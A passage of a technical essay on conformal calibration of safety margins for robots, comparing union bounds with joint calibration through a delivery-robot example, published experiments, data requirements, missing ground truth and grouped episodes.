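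The delivery robot's problem is harder in two respects. Chang and Ahmed compare the planned path, rather than the path the car drove, with the recorded traffic. Their score therefore leaves out localization and control errors, and the recorded road users could not react to the new plan. The robot's engineers would have to score the path the robot took.

In a separate simulation, Chang and Ahmed let the car switch to another trajectory when the predicted clearance was negative. The average minimum clearance was 1.24 m, compared with 1.22 m for the original planner, but this difference is too small to show an improvement. They claim no guarantee for this version because they did not calibrate the switching rule. A guarantee would require freezing the complete driving policy and then calibrating it.

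### A bound for one controller

The delivery robot has the same problem. Changing the margin changes how the robot drives, which can invalidate the bound even for a single component. A combined margin also depends on the plan by definition.

One solution is to finalize the controller before certifying it. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use calibration to decide when a learned backup controller should take over from the normal one. They acknowledge that the guarantee for this step may fail, because the finished system can visit different states from those in the calibration runs. They therefore freeze the switching rule and calibrate again on new runs of the finished system, recording the smallest safety margin in each run.

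The robot's engineers could similarly choose a margin of 0.40 m from pilot runs, freeze the controller and record 99 new crossings. If q is at most 0.40 m, the controller passes. The probability that it passes and then has a shortfall of more than 0.40 m in the next crossing is at most 6%. If it fails, they have to increase the margin and record new crossings, and each new attempt gives an inadequate controller another chance to pass by luck.

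If engineers can replay each episode with different margins, they can calibrate the choice of margin directly. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) does this for robots that must choose a route after being damaged. For each of 100 calibration robots, it computes how often the planner would select an impassable route at each margin on a fixed list. A larger margin can make the planner switch to a worse route, so the method replaces each failure rate with the highest rate at that margin or any larger one. It then calibrates the margin so that a new robot's expected failure rate stays within the target.

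A third option is a score that covers many plans at once. Chang and Ahmed point out that taking the largest score over all 15 candidates would certify all of them, whichever the car selects. Natraj and colleagues define their score as the largest deviation over every control sequence that solves the task on the approximate model. The resulting bound works with any planner, but they cannot run every such sequence on the real robot, so they use a finite selection. Both scores are at least as large as the score for one selected plan, so the planner has to keep at least as large a margin.

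None of this helps if pedestrians react to the new controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not if the car accelerated. After each change of plan, the paper's method enlarges the old bound by the most that the new plan could shift the pedestrian's path. This requires assuming a limit on how strongly pedestrians react. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* uses a similar allowance when a team of robots updates its margins.

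### A bound for one claim

A bound of 0.27 m on e₁ + e₂ + e₃ does not limit e₁ alone, which could be 1 m if the other errors offset it. If another proof needs a limit on the localization error, for instance to show that the robot stops in front of the right door, the engineers have to calibrate again. With separate or joint bounds, they could reuse the existing limit.

If the operator wants a single probability that both claims hold, the engineers can apply the union bound or the joint maximum to the claims instead of the components. They would either divide δ between the two margins or calibrate the larger of the two normalized shortfalls. Calibrating the margins still helps when a few claims depend on many components, but a robot with dozens of separate safety requirements may be better off with bounds on its components.

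*JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates the complete predicted trajectory instead of each prediction stage, so errors from different stages can cancel. But it still bounds each coordinate of the robot's pose at every time step, rather than only the combined safety margin, so engineers can check several safety constraints against the same bounds.

A combined margin also gives little help with diagnosis. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues note that their indirect method can identify which part of a requirement the system may violate, which could help a planner choose another route, but the direct method cannot do this. Zhao and colleagues accept some extra caution in their indirect versions to get this information. Engineers who also record the component errors can still investigate a large shortfall afterwards, though the calibrated margin gives no guarantee about any single component.

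Teams should examine the individual components' errors even when the combined margin is small. Suppose localization consistently places the robot 20 cm too far from the pedestrian, while the forecast places the pedestrian 20 cm too close to the robot. The two errors cancel, so the calibrated margin correctly includes no allowance for them. If only the localization error is corrected, the planned distances become 20 cm too short and the robot is too cautious. If only the forecast error is corrected, the true distances are 20 cm shorter than planned, and the old margin may no longer be enough.

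## How much the union bound costs in practice

If each of the delivery robot's three components has a miss rate of 0.02, the share of crossings with at least one miss can be anywhere from 2%, when the misses all coincide, to the union bound's 6%, when they never do. Joint calibration lets the engineers use smaller error bounds when the share is near 2%, but makes almost no difference when it is near 6%. How much smaller the bounds can be also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An experiment that reports only the difference in bound size mixes this effect with the effect of overlapping misses, so it helps to work out the two separately first.

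### How often misses coincide

The table gives the true chance of at least one miss for three bounds, each with a miss rate of 0.02, and for 60 bounds, each with a miss rate of 0.001. The union bound gives 0.06 in both cases. The rows with a correlation assume normally distributed errors with the same correlation between every pair, and count only errors in one direction, such as a pedestrian being closer than forecast.

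| How the errors are related | 3 bounds at 0.02 | 60 bounds at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses never coincide | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Independent | 0.0588 | 0.0583 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| Misses always coincide | 0.020 | 0.001 |

Independence costs almost nothing, even with 60 bounds. The loss comes from positive dependence.

With three bounds, the union bound greatly overstates the chance of a miss only when the errors have strong positive dependence. At a correlation of 0.5, the true chance that at least one error exceeds its 2% bound is still 0.051, compared with the union bound's 0.06, because correlation mostly reflects ordinary errors and misses are extreme ones. When one error exceeds its bound, a second exceeds its own only about 17% of the time.

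Suppose the three components' errors are unrelated on most days, but low sun on a wet floor makes all three miss together. If half of each component's misses happen in those conditions and the other half fall in separate crossings, only 4% of crossings contain a miss, compared with the union bound of 6%, although the correlation between the errors may be small. Counting coinciding misses is therefore a better way to measure how much the union bound overstates the risk than computing a correlation coefficient.

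With 60 bounds, the same correlation makes the union bound far more conservative. Timans and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated equally correlated normal errors with up to 20 tests. The true error rate under the union bound fell as the correlation rose, and it fell faster with more tests.

### How much smaller the bounds could be

If the true miss rate is 0.02 instead of 0.06, the engineers could have tripled each component's miss rate. How many centimetres this saves depends on the tail of the error distribution.

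The table shows the most that joint calibration could save, which happens when all m errors, relative to their scales, rise and fall together. It gives the bound at miss rate δ/m divided by the bound at δ, for δ = 0.06 and a large calibration set. The normal errors can now go in either direction. For the power law, the chance of an error larger than b is proportional to 1/b³, so doubling b divides that chance by eight.

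| Error distribution | m = 3 | m = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Exponential | 1.39 | 2.46 |
| Power law with exponent 3 | 1.44 | 3.91 |

With three components, the union bound makes the resulting bounds at most 24% to 44% too large, depending on the tail. With 60 components, they could be almost four times too large.

These are upper limits, and the figures are much smaller under moderate dependence. For the one-directional normal errors in the first table, joint calibration would shrink the three bounds by 24% if the misses always coincided, but by less than 4% if the correlation were 0.5.

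A stricter target makes the union bound relatively less loose if large errors are exponentially rare, but not if they follow a power law. With exponential errors, lowering δ from 0.06 to 0.001 reduces the ratio for three components from 1.39 to 1.16, because all the bounds are already far out in a tail that drops quickly. With the power law, the ratio stays at 1.44 for any δ.

### Combining time steps

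Cleaveland and colleagues compared their weighted joint score with the union bound on two simulated forecasting tasks, both with a target of 95%. In the first, a neural network predicted a pedestrian's position at 20 steps over the next 2.5 seconds. They had 1,291 trajectories and used 646 for calibration, including 50 to choose the weights. In the second, a network predicted the altitude of an F-16 at 25 steps, and they used 1,000 of the 1,900 flights for calibration. They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data.

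| Task | Joint score | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 20 steps | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F-16 altitude, 25 steps | 95.3% | 99.3% |

The percentages are the shares of test trajectories that stayed within their bounds at every step. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the region sizes instead of listing them. The joint regions were smaller in both tasks, and the relative improvement was larger for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest this is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails, and they show that the gap between the 1 − δ and 1 − δ/T quantiles, where T is the number of steps, is much wider for the pedestrians.

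A rough check from the coverage figures indicates that misses clustered within trajectories about as much in the pedestrian task as in the F-16 task, which supports the explanation from the tails. The sum of the miss rates of all the steps, divided by the share of trajectories with any miss, gives the average number of missed steps in a trajectory that has at least one. If the union bound used all 646 pedestrian trajectories, then at a miss rate of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 the bound for each step is the largest of the 646 errors, which a new trajectory exceeds with probability 1/647. Over 20 steps these probabilities add up to 3.1%, but only about 0.55% of the test trajectories had a miss, so those that did missed about six steps each on average. For the F-16, the same calculation with 1,000 flights gives a sum of 5.0% and a share of 0.7%, or about seven steps each.

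Rounding accounts for a smaller part of the difference. The union bound allowed the pedestrian predictor 5% in total, but the bounds used only 3.1%, because the method can exclude only whole trajectories and had to round 1.6 down to one at each step. A larger calibration set would have removed this part of the difference. For the F-16, 0.002 × 1,001 is just over two, so rounding had almost no effect.

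One practical benefit of a union bound that covers 99.3% is that an unlucky calibration set rarely pushes its coverage below the 95% target. In the F-16 experiment, the joint score's measured coverage averaged 95.3%, with a standard deviation across trials of 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on how many flights were used to choose the weights. A sizeable share of the trials must therefore have ended below 95%. The union bound's coverage averaged more than four points above the target, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A slightly stricter level for the joint score would give similar protection with less excess coverage.

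In *TRACE-CRC*, Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues (2026) measure the size of error bounds for radio-channel forecasts. They predict how a wireless signal will travel between a moving user and an antenna array over the next 20 time steps. A transmitter needs this forecast to aim its signal, and a large error at one step can spoil the plan. The researchers calibrated on 300 simulated trajectories, tested on 700, and aimed to cover 90% of complete trajectories. The radius in the table is the size of the error bound, averaged over steps and trajectories.

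| Method | Trajectories covered | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% bounds, no correction | 71.0% | 10.73 |
| Union bound | 96.8% | 20.00 |
| Joint maximum without scales | 88.2% | 19.52 |
| Joint maximum above a provisional bound for each step | 90.3% | 14.30 |
| TRACE-CRC | 93.3% | 13.64 |

The steps are strongly dependent. Separate 90% bounds all held in 71% of trajectories, compared with the roughly 12% expected if the steps were independent. The union bound's average radius is 40% larger than that of the joint maximum with provisional bounds.

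Replacing the union bound with a joint maximum without scales leaves the radius almost the same. Nearly all of the improvement comes from letting the bound grow over the horizon. Rezaei and colleagues found the same in an ablation of their own method. The average was 24.37 with a single radius for everything, 15.78 with a scale for each step, and 13.64 when they also sorted the trajectories into an easier and a harder group based on the forecast alone.

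Rounding also loosens the union bound here. With 300 trajectories and a miss rate of 0.10/20 = 0.005 per step, the method takes the largest recorded error at each step, so a single unusual trajectory can determine the radius at that step. Rezaei and colleagues report that the radius jumps sharply at several steps. They also tried the Šidák correction, which allows a slightly larger miss rate by assuming independence. It selected the same errors, so the results were identical.

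The comparison uses a single split into calibration and test trajectories for all the methods, which is one weakness. Rezaei and colleagues measure spread by rerunning the prediction model, so their figures leave out the variation that comes from the choice of split. With 300 calibration trajectories, a method that aims for 90% coverage could easily get 88.2% by chance.

### Combining different quantities

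The delivery robot's engineers can take the maximum over time for each component and still use a union bound across the three components. Experiments that combine different quantities are more relevant to how they should combine the components.

Timans and colleagues used three public datasets in which one model predicts several numbers from the same inputs. They aimed to cover all of those numbers at once with probability 90%. They set aside a fifth of the data for calibration and averaged the results over 100 random trials. The last column compares the average width of the union bound's intervals with that of their rank method, which covered 90% to 91% on all three datasets.

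| Data | Quantities | Covered without correction | Same, if independent | Covered by union bound | Extra width of union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website traffic | 3 | 83% | 73% | 95% | 45% |
| River flow | 8 | 50% | 43% | 92% | 18% |
| Product prices | 16 | 50% | 19% | 96% | 41% |

The number of quantities doesn't reliably predict how conservative the union bound is, since it is more conservative for three website measurements than for eight river measurements. The uncorrected coverage explains part of this. If the eight river errors were independent, separate 90% bounds would all hold at once 43% of the time, and the measured coverage is only slightly higher. The river errors seldom exceed their bounds together, so the union bound is only slightly conservative. The 16 price errors exceed theirs together much more often.

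The website data seem to combine dependence with heavy tails. With three normal errors, the extra width at this target could not exceed 29% in large samples, even if all three intervals always missed together. The 45% figure therefore suggests heavier tails, but it is the least certain of the three because the dataset has only 1,137 rows and the width of the union bound's intervals varied a lot between trials.

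At these calibration sizes, the rank method's miss rate can exceed the target, but by less than one percentage point, which is too little to undermine the comparison.

Timans and colleagues also tested an unscaled maximum. Its intervals were 27% narrower than the union bound's on the price data and 6% narrower on the river data, but 15% wider on the website data. So a joint method with poorly chosen scales can produce wider intervals than the union bound.

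Li and colleagues found smaller differences with COINS. They tested their two-stage diagnosis of skin diseases on the records of 366 patients, with a target of 10% for the total miss rate. An equal Bonferroni split missed in 8.4% of cases and left an average of 0.935 diagnoses in the final set. COINS with the same split missed in 10.0% and left an average of 0.913, so the union bound made the sets about 2% larger. (The averages are below one because some sets are empty.) Without any correction, 15.7% of cases had a miss. The rate would have been 19% if the two stages missed independently and 10% if they always missed together, so COINS had only a little overlap to recover.

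In a second experiment, Li and colleagues combined five scores for the same outcome on eight datasets. They took an unequal split that another method had learned for separate calibration and used it with both separate calibration and COINS. With 200 calibration rows and a 90% target, separate calibration gave intervals 2% to 20% longer than COINS did, and about 5% longer on a typical dataset. The difference was largest for the number of comments on blog posts, where a few posts probably attract far more comments than the rest.

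The separately calibrated intervals covered only 90.4% to 92.3%, so the union bound wasted little of the error allowance, even though five predictions of one number should often go wrong together. The likely reason is that the learned split gives most of the allowance to one or two useful scores, which leaves little to waste on the others. Some of the remaining difference comes from rounding.

### A joint method that covered more than the union bound

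In the experiments so far, the union bound covers more than the target and joint calibration comes close to the target. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, reports the reverse for a pipeline of three language models. The first finds names in news sentences, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns one of 18 types, such as person or organization. Kotte calibrated an unscaled maximum of the three scores on 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500.

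| Target | Union bound: covered | Average set size | Joint maximum: covered | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.083 | 96.4% | 1.083 |
| 90% | 93.4% | 1.083 | 96.4% | 1.083 |
| 80% | 88.7% | 1.083 | 76.6% | 1.011 |

Kotte presents the second row as a gain of three percentage points with no increase in set size. But coverage above the target is normally a sign of conservatism, since loosening a bound raises coverage, up to 100% for an infinite bound. A user who asks for 90% accepts misses in 10% of cases in exchange for tighter bounds, so a method with 96.4% coverage has a higher threshold than that user needed.

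In this experiment, the average set size does not change over this range of thresholds, so it does not measure the downside of a higher threshold. Higher coverage at the same size is therefore not necessarily an advantage. Separate thresholds without any correction also produced sets with an average size of 1.083, though they covered only 86.5% at the 90% target.

The joint maximum covered 96.4% against a 90% target, most likely because of ties among the calibration scores. With 1,000 exchangeable calibration sentences and no ties, its average coverage could not exceed 90.1%. Coverage was the same at the 90% and 95% targets. It also did not vary over five resamplings, which Kotte attributes to the threshold being the same every time. The threshold is the 901st smallest score for the 90% target and the 951st for the 95% target. If both are the same number, at least 51 calibration sentences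 share it. The method cannot separate these sentences, so it must cover all of them or none, and coverage rises above the target.

Missing scales cannot raise the coverage by themselves, but they affect which stage sets the threshold. The third model's scores cluster near 0.01 for common types and near 0.77 for rare ones. If the shared threshold has to be above 0.77 to accept the rare types, a name can pass with an equally uncertain score from the first model. The ties could also come from the upper cluster.

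The 76.6% coverage at the 80% target needs a different explanation, because ties can only raise coverage. The likelier cause is that the calibration and test sentences were not exchangeable. In one of Kotte's checks, which used the first model alone and a 95% target, coverage on the test sentences was 90.6%. When Kotte shuffled the calibration and test sentences together and divided them again, coverage averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the original test sentences were evidently harder than the calibration sentences. This would also explain why Kotte's best unequal Bonferroni split, with rates that add up to 0.10, covered only 83.4%. For the 76.6%, Kotte suggests that the distribution of the joint maximum becomes flat at high miss rates, but that would not push the average coverage of a valid method below its target.

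With fewer calibration sentences, the union bound again has higher coverage and larger sets than the joint maximum, as it usually does. At 200 sentences and a 90% target, the union bound covered 96.4% with an average set size of 1.27, and the joint maximum covered 93.4% with an average set size of 1.12.

A more basic problem is that each score is computed from the model's confidence in its own answer, without using the true answer. A sentence counts as covered if all three models' confidence is high enough, even if one of their answers is wrong. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be calibrating the localization network's reported uncertainty without ever measuring the robot's actual position. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how conservative the union bound is when the scores measure actual errors.

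Kotte also built synthetic pipelines with up to six stages. Without correction, the joint coverage of six stages fell to about 53%, which matches the 0.9⁶ expected for independent stages. The union bound is only slightly conservative in that case.

### What the experiments mean for three robot components

None of these experiments evaluates perception, a dynamics model and a predictor of other agents in the same episodes. How often all three miss together has to be measured on the particular robot and cannot be inferred from results on river gauges or skin diseases.

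The evidence on time steps applies best to the delivery robot. Pedestrian positions, aircraft altitudes and radio channels have little in common, but in all three, a trajectory with one miss usually had several, and the union bound over steps gave coverage far above the target. The robot's forecast errors also build up along a trajectory, so the engineers can expect noticeably less conservative bounds if they replace the 20 separate bounds per component with one scaled maximum over time.

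The experiments of Timans and colleagues are the nearest comparison for the robot's three components, but they probably exaggerate the dependence between misses. In those experiments, one model predicted all the quantities from the same inputs, whereas the robot's components are separate models with partly different inputs. Localization and pedestrian tracking share a camera, so some of their misses should coincide. The motion model's errors depend more on the floor and the tyres. In the network-security agents that Li tested, the misses of two successive steps had a correlation of 0.30, so about a third of each step's misses coincided with a miss in the other.

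Suppose the robot is similar, with a third of each component's misses falling in crossings where all three miss and the rest in separate crossings. The true chance of any miss is then 0.047 instead of 0.06. With the exponential errors from the earlier example, joint calibration would cut the total margin by about 15 cm, from 2.35 m to 2.20 m. The engineers could save almost as much, 14 cm, by keeping separate bounds and choosing the best unequal split, which requires no joint records.

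A modest number of joint records would show whether the robot is an extreme case. If each component has a miss rate of 6%, about 17 of 100 crossings should contain a miss when the misses are independent, and about six when they always coincide. A hundred crossings are enough to distinguish these two cases, but not to distinguish independence from the example with a third of the misses in common, where the expected number is 14.

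## What data each method needs

The union bound can use the data each team has already recorded about its own component. A joint score needs far fewer recordings, but each must cover all the components running together, and most teams do not have such recordings.

### What a joint record contains

For the delivery robot, a joint record is one crossing for which the engineers know the robot's true pose (its position and heading) at every step, the true states it reached after its commands, and the pedestrian's true path. The robot must run the software it will use in service, because how it drives affects its components' errors.

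The robot cannot supply these true values, since its own localization is under test. Fixed cameras or a surveying instrument have to track it from outside. The same track shows where the robot was and where its commands took it, so it covers both localization and the motion model. If the motion model also predicts speed, the engineers have to measure speed too. Jahanshahi and Chen score the error in the whole state, so they need the true state. They assume it is available during calibration and acknowledge that this limits where their method applies. A team that already tracks its robot only has to track the pedestrian as well.

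In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, a robot has to visit two places whose positions it reads from noisy sensors. Every calibration sample contains both readings and both true positions, and the score is the larger of the two errors. Kim and colleagues require each calibration example to contain all the observations and object motions that their claim covers. They used 1,000 examples in their simulation study, but few teams could track 1,000 real crossings.

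The true values also have to include anything the software missed. Chang and Ahmed tested a predictor that considers at most 12 road users, but they measured the actual clearance to every vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle in the recording. Otherwise, a cyclist the predictor left out could not have raised a score.

A combined safety margin needs less data. Engineers only have to know the planned and true distances between the robot and the pedestrian at each step, and one overhead camera might be enough to measure the true distance.

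### What separate datasets can support

Separate datasets for each component are enough for the union bound, provided that each dataset represents the conditions in which the robot will work. For example, the localization data can come from runs in a motion-capture hall, the motion-model data from runs on a test track, and the pedestrian-forecast data from a public driving dataset. These datasets cannot support a tighter bound, because they do not show which errors occur together.

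If the engineers created joint records by randomly pairing each hall run with a track run and a recorded pedestrian, the three errors would be independent in those records, even if they are dependent on the real robot. The resulting bounds would be almost the same as those from the union bound, but they would not be guaranteed to hold under every form of dependence, as the union bound's are.

A statistical model of the dependence could fill in the missing parts of incomplete records, but the guarantee would no longer cover the complete claim. In *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025) calibrate a model that predicts several quantities, using records in which some of the true values are missing. They model the errors as normally distributed and convert the known part of each record into a score between 0 and 1, so that records with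 different gaps can be compared. The guarantee covers only the observed quantities. In a test with a 90% target, they deleted values at random from the calibration records of eight datasets. The prediction regions then covered all the quantities together in 85% to 89% of cases on six datasets and in about 81% on the other two. A nine-point shortfall in the robot's coverage would raise its miss rate from 6% to 15%.

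### How many episodes a finite bound takes

With n episodes and a miss rate of α, the bound is finite only if ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the place of the chosen score, is at most n. Since n is a whole number, the condition is (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The table applies this to the robot. The last two columns give the average bound as a multiple of the score's scale σ, assuming the score has an exponential tail.

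| What the engineers calibrate | Miss rate per bound | Minimum episodes | Average bound at the minimum | Bound with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint score | 0.06 | 16 joint records | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Three separate bounds | 0.02 | 49 per component | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Sixty separate bounds | 0.001 | 999 per component | 7.5 | 6.9 |

A combined margin also needs 16 crossings, and the COINS method needs 49 joint records. With 60 bounds, each team can use the same 999 episodes for all 20 of its time steps. If it takes the maximum over the time steps first, it needs only 49 episodes.

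An unequal split changes how many episodes each team needs. The best split in the earlier exponential example allowed miss rates of 0.01 for localization, 0.01 for the motion model and 0.04 for the pedestrian forecast. The minimum is then 99 episodes each for localization and the motion model, and 24 for the forecast. This may suit the engineers, since a robot can repeat test runs by itself, but someone has to find and track pedestrians.

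With the minimum number of records, the bound is the largest recorded score, so a single odd crossing can determine it. In the exponential example, increasing the number of joint records from 16 to 99 reduces the bound's standard deviation between calibration sets from 1.3σ to 0.4σ, and its average from 3.4σ to 2.9σ. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) reports similar instability in classification, where coverage varies more between runs with fewer labelled calibration examples.

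Chang and Ahmed show how much a bound can vary with 50 calibration drives. They calibrated their single-future method separately in three cities, with a 10% miss rate. The correction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh, 0.66 m in Boston and 2.70 m in Singapore, where a few drives had very large errors. Fifty drives are too few to tell whether Singapore is harder, and Chang and Ahmed do not conclude that it is. When they instead used the average over the worst tenth of the sampled futures, the corrections were between 0.02 and 0.24 m.

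The minimum also excludes any data that the engineers use to choose scales. They don't need joint records for this, because a scale describes the typical error of one component at one step. The guarantee holds for any scales chosen in advance, so the engineers can estimate them with data from the hall, the test track and the public dataset, and save every joint record for the threshold. Only methods that optimize the scales for how the errors depend on each other require joint records to choose them.

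### A guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn

These minimum sizes ensure an average miss rate of at most 6% over calibration sets, but the miss rate with the one set a team draws can be higher than 6%.

For a joint score, the engineers can calculate this risk exactly if the crossings are independent draws and the scores have a continuous distribution. Replace each score with the share of all possible crossings that would score lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The bound is the lth largest of the n recorded scores, where l = ⌊(n+1)δ⌋, and its share is the probability that a new crossing respects it. The lth largest of n independent uniform numbers follows a beta distribution, so

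coverage ~ Beta(n+1−l, l).

With n = 99 and δ = 0.06, l is 6. The true miss rate exceeds 6% exactly when at most five of the 99 recorded crossings belong to the worst 6% of all crossings. This happens for 45% of calibration sets, and a team with such a set would have a bound that fails more often than the operator allowed.

To reduce this risk to at most 5%, the engineers have to use a larger recorded score as the bound. The third-largest of the 99 scores is too small for 5.9% of calibration sets, so they need the second-largest, which is too small for only 1.6%. In the exponential example, using the second-largest score instead of the sixth-largest raises the average bound from 2.9σ to 4.2σ. This 44% increase is slightly more than the largest increase that the union bound over three components could cause with the same errors. With 999 crossings, the same protection raises the bound by only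 about 8%.

Lindemann and colleagues give simpler formulas for the stricter level. If β is the acceptable chance of a bad calibration set, one formula replaces the level 1 − δ with

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

With δ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, this formula needs about 450 crossings to give a finite bound. A second formula, meant for small δ, needs about 290. The exact calculation needs 49, because the largest of n scores is too small with probability 0.94ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 49.

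With separate bounds, the teams also have to divide β among themselves. For example, three teams could each use 1.67% to keep the total at 5%.

| What the engineers calibrate | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| One joint score | 16 joint records | 49 joint records |
| Three separate bounds | 49 per component | 203 per component |
| Sixty separate bounds | 999 per component | 7,087 per component |

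The figure of 203 is higher than necessary if the three datasets are independent, as hall runs, track runs and public recordings normally are. The operator only needs the sum of the three miss rates to stay below 6%, and luckier datasets for some components can offset an unlucky one for another. If each team uses its largest recorded error as the bound, about 105 episodes per component are enough to be 95% sure that the sum is below 6%.

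### When the truth is missing

If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the tracking cameras may not record the true path, and the engineers may want to drop that crossing. But the van probably blocked the robot's view too, which makes its forecast worse. Suppose the path is missing in 10% of crossings, and the engineers calibrate on the rest at a 6% miss rate. If the bound fails in 40% of the dropped crossings, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 40% = 9.4%.

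Calibrating only on known outcomes can bias coverage in either direction. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, study predictions of which event, if any, will happen to a person within a fixed period. Outcomes are unknown for some people because they leave the study early. People with an early event are more likely to have a known outcome because they only have to be followed until it happens. In simulations with a 90% target, coverage was 87.2% when 22% of people had no event. When 54% had none, coverage was between 90.5% and 93.8%, depending on how many people left early. These errors occurred even though the predictor used the true probabilities. The share of missing outcomes therefore does not show whether dropping them is safe.

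Weighting can correct the bias. If a certain kind of crossing yields a complete record only half the time, each complete record of that kind counts twice. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) notes that weighted calibration has an exact guarantee when the probabilities of getting a complete record are known, but that data are rarely missing completely at random. Engineers usually have to estimate the probabilities. In Yang and Zhao's simulations, weighting kept coverage within 1.2 percentage points of the target when people left the study at random. In another simulation, where the chance of leaving differed between two groups, coverage was 82.9% with weights that ignored the difference and 95.0% with weights estimated separately for each group. Weighting cannot help if some kind of crossing never yields a complete record, for example because the cameras cannot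 see behind the van.

A safer approach is to give an incomplete record the largest score it could have. Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data*, prove that this keeps the guarantee when each calibration example has several candidate labels, one of which is correct. No score can be lower than its true value, so the threshold cannot be too low, whatever the reason for the missing information. They also find that the approach usually makes the prediction sets unnecessarily large.

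If the pedestrian could have been anywhere, the largest possible score is infinite, the same score that Kim and colleagues give to missing predictions. With 99 crossings and δ = 0.06, the bound stays finite with up to five infinite scores. With three, it becomes the third-largest score of the 96 complete crossings, which makes it about 26% larger on average in the exponential example. Separate bounds stay finite with fewer missing paths. A pedestrian bound calibrated at 0.02 is the second-largest of 99 scores, so two missing paths make it infinite.

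The engineers can often use a finite error instead of an infinite one. Suppose the cameras lose the pedestrian for half a second, and the engineers assume that nobody there moves faster than 2 m/s. Throughout the gap, the pedestrian must then be within 0.5 m of either the last position recorded before the gap or the first one recorded after it. The largest forecast error consistent with this is finite and may not affect the bound.

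They can also prevent much of the bias by choosing at random which crossings to track. The untracked crossings are then no harder on average than the tracked ones, so it is safe to leave them out. Gaps within the tracked crossings still need one of the other remedies.

### What counts as one episode

Counting episodes is harder when the recordings come in groups. Suppose the engineers record 99 crossings over five days, about 20 a day. One day in ten is wet, and errors on wet days are always larger than on dry ones. There is a 59% chance that all five days are dry. If they are, the bound fails in 6% of dry crossings and in every wet one, or about 15% of all crossings. If any of the five days is wet, the bound is larger and fails less often. Averaged over all possible sets of five days, the bound still fails in about 10% of crossings, compared with the 6% that the engineers expected from 99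 exchangeable crossings.

The same problem arises if the team hires five people to play the pedestrian. Each person walks differently, so 99 crossings by these five provide little evidence of how a sixth person would walk.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adapts split conformal prediction to this situation. The method assumes that whole groups are exchangeable, and that the observations within each group are too. With G groups, each group gets a total weight of 1/(G+1), divided equally among its observations, and the remaining 1/(G+1) goes to an infinite score. The bound is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − δ. It is finite only if 1/(G+1) is at most δ, so the robot's engineers need at least 16 days, however many crossings they record on each. The guarantee covers one crossing on a new day.

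Engineers could also pick one crossing at random from each day and calibrate in the usual way. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) notes that this is valid but ignores most of the data. It recommends repeating the random selection, which makes the result more stable.

If the claim is about a whole group, engineers can use the largest score in each group. For example, a car may make many planning decisions in a single drive, and these share the same roads, traffic and weather. Chang and Ahmed reduce each drive to its largest score, so a drive counts as one calibration unit however many decisions it contains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound then holds for every evaluated decision in a new drive, however the decisions depend on each other.

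An operator may also want a claim about several crossings that are exchangeable and don't fall into groups, such as the next ten. *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) compares ways to make such claims. Suppose the chance of any miss in ten crossings must be at most 6%. A union bound then allows each crossing a miss rate of 0.6% and needs 166 calibration crossings. Dividing the calibration data into blocks of ten and using the highest score in each block needs 16 blocks, or 160 crossings.

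Their own method uses the fact that every way of interleaving the old and new scores by size is equally likely. This helps most when the operator can accept an occasional miss. If the engineers use the largest of n calibration scores as the bound, at least two of the ten new scores exceed it only when the two largest of all n + 10 scores are both new. The probability of this is 90/((n+10)(n+9)), which falls below 6% at n = 30. With 30 joint records, the engineers can therefore claim with 94% probability that at least nine of the next ten crossings will have no miss.

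## What still holds when inputs, components or dependence change

Separate bounds are attractive mainly because each team can calibrate its component alone and replace it without disturbing the others. The union bound holds under any dependence between the errors, but it adds the miss rates that the components have when running in the robot. A team that tested its component on different inputs has measured a different miss rate.

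### Bounds calibrated on other inputs

The delivery robot's motion-model team starts every test drive from a surveyed position and heading. During a crossing, the model starts from the position and heading estimated by camera localization. If the estimated heading is 3° off, the prediction for a point 5 m ahead is 26 cm off, even if the motion model is perfect. The team measured its miss rate of 0.02 on track data without such errors, so that rate does not apply to the predictions the planner uses.

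The pedestrian forecast has the same problem if the team calibrated it on hand-labelled recordings. Suppose the predictor estimates walking speed from two positions half a second apart, and the robot's camera gets each position wrong by 5 cm, in opposite directions. The speed is then off by 0.2 m/s, and the forecast for two seconds ahead is off by 45 cm. The simple margin b₁ + b₂ + b₃ relies on errors not growing as they pass through the next component, but here an error of 5 cm grows to 45 cm.

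One repair keeps the track data and allows for the worst localization error. Let x be the true starting pose, x̂ the estimate, f the motion model and y the place where the robot ends up. Then

|y − f(x̂)| ≤ |y − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ b₂ + L·b₁.

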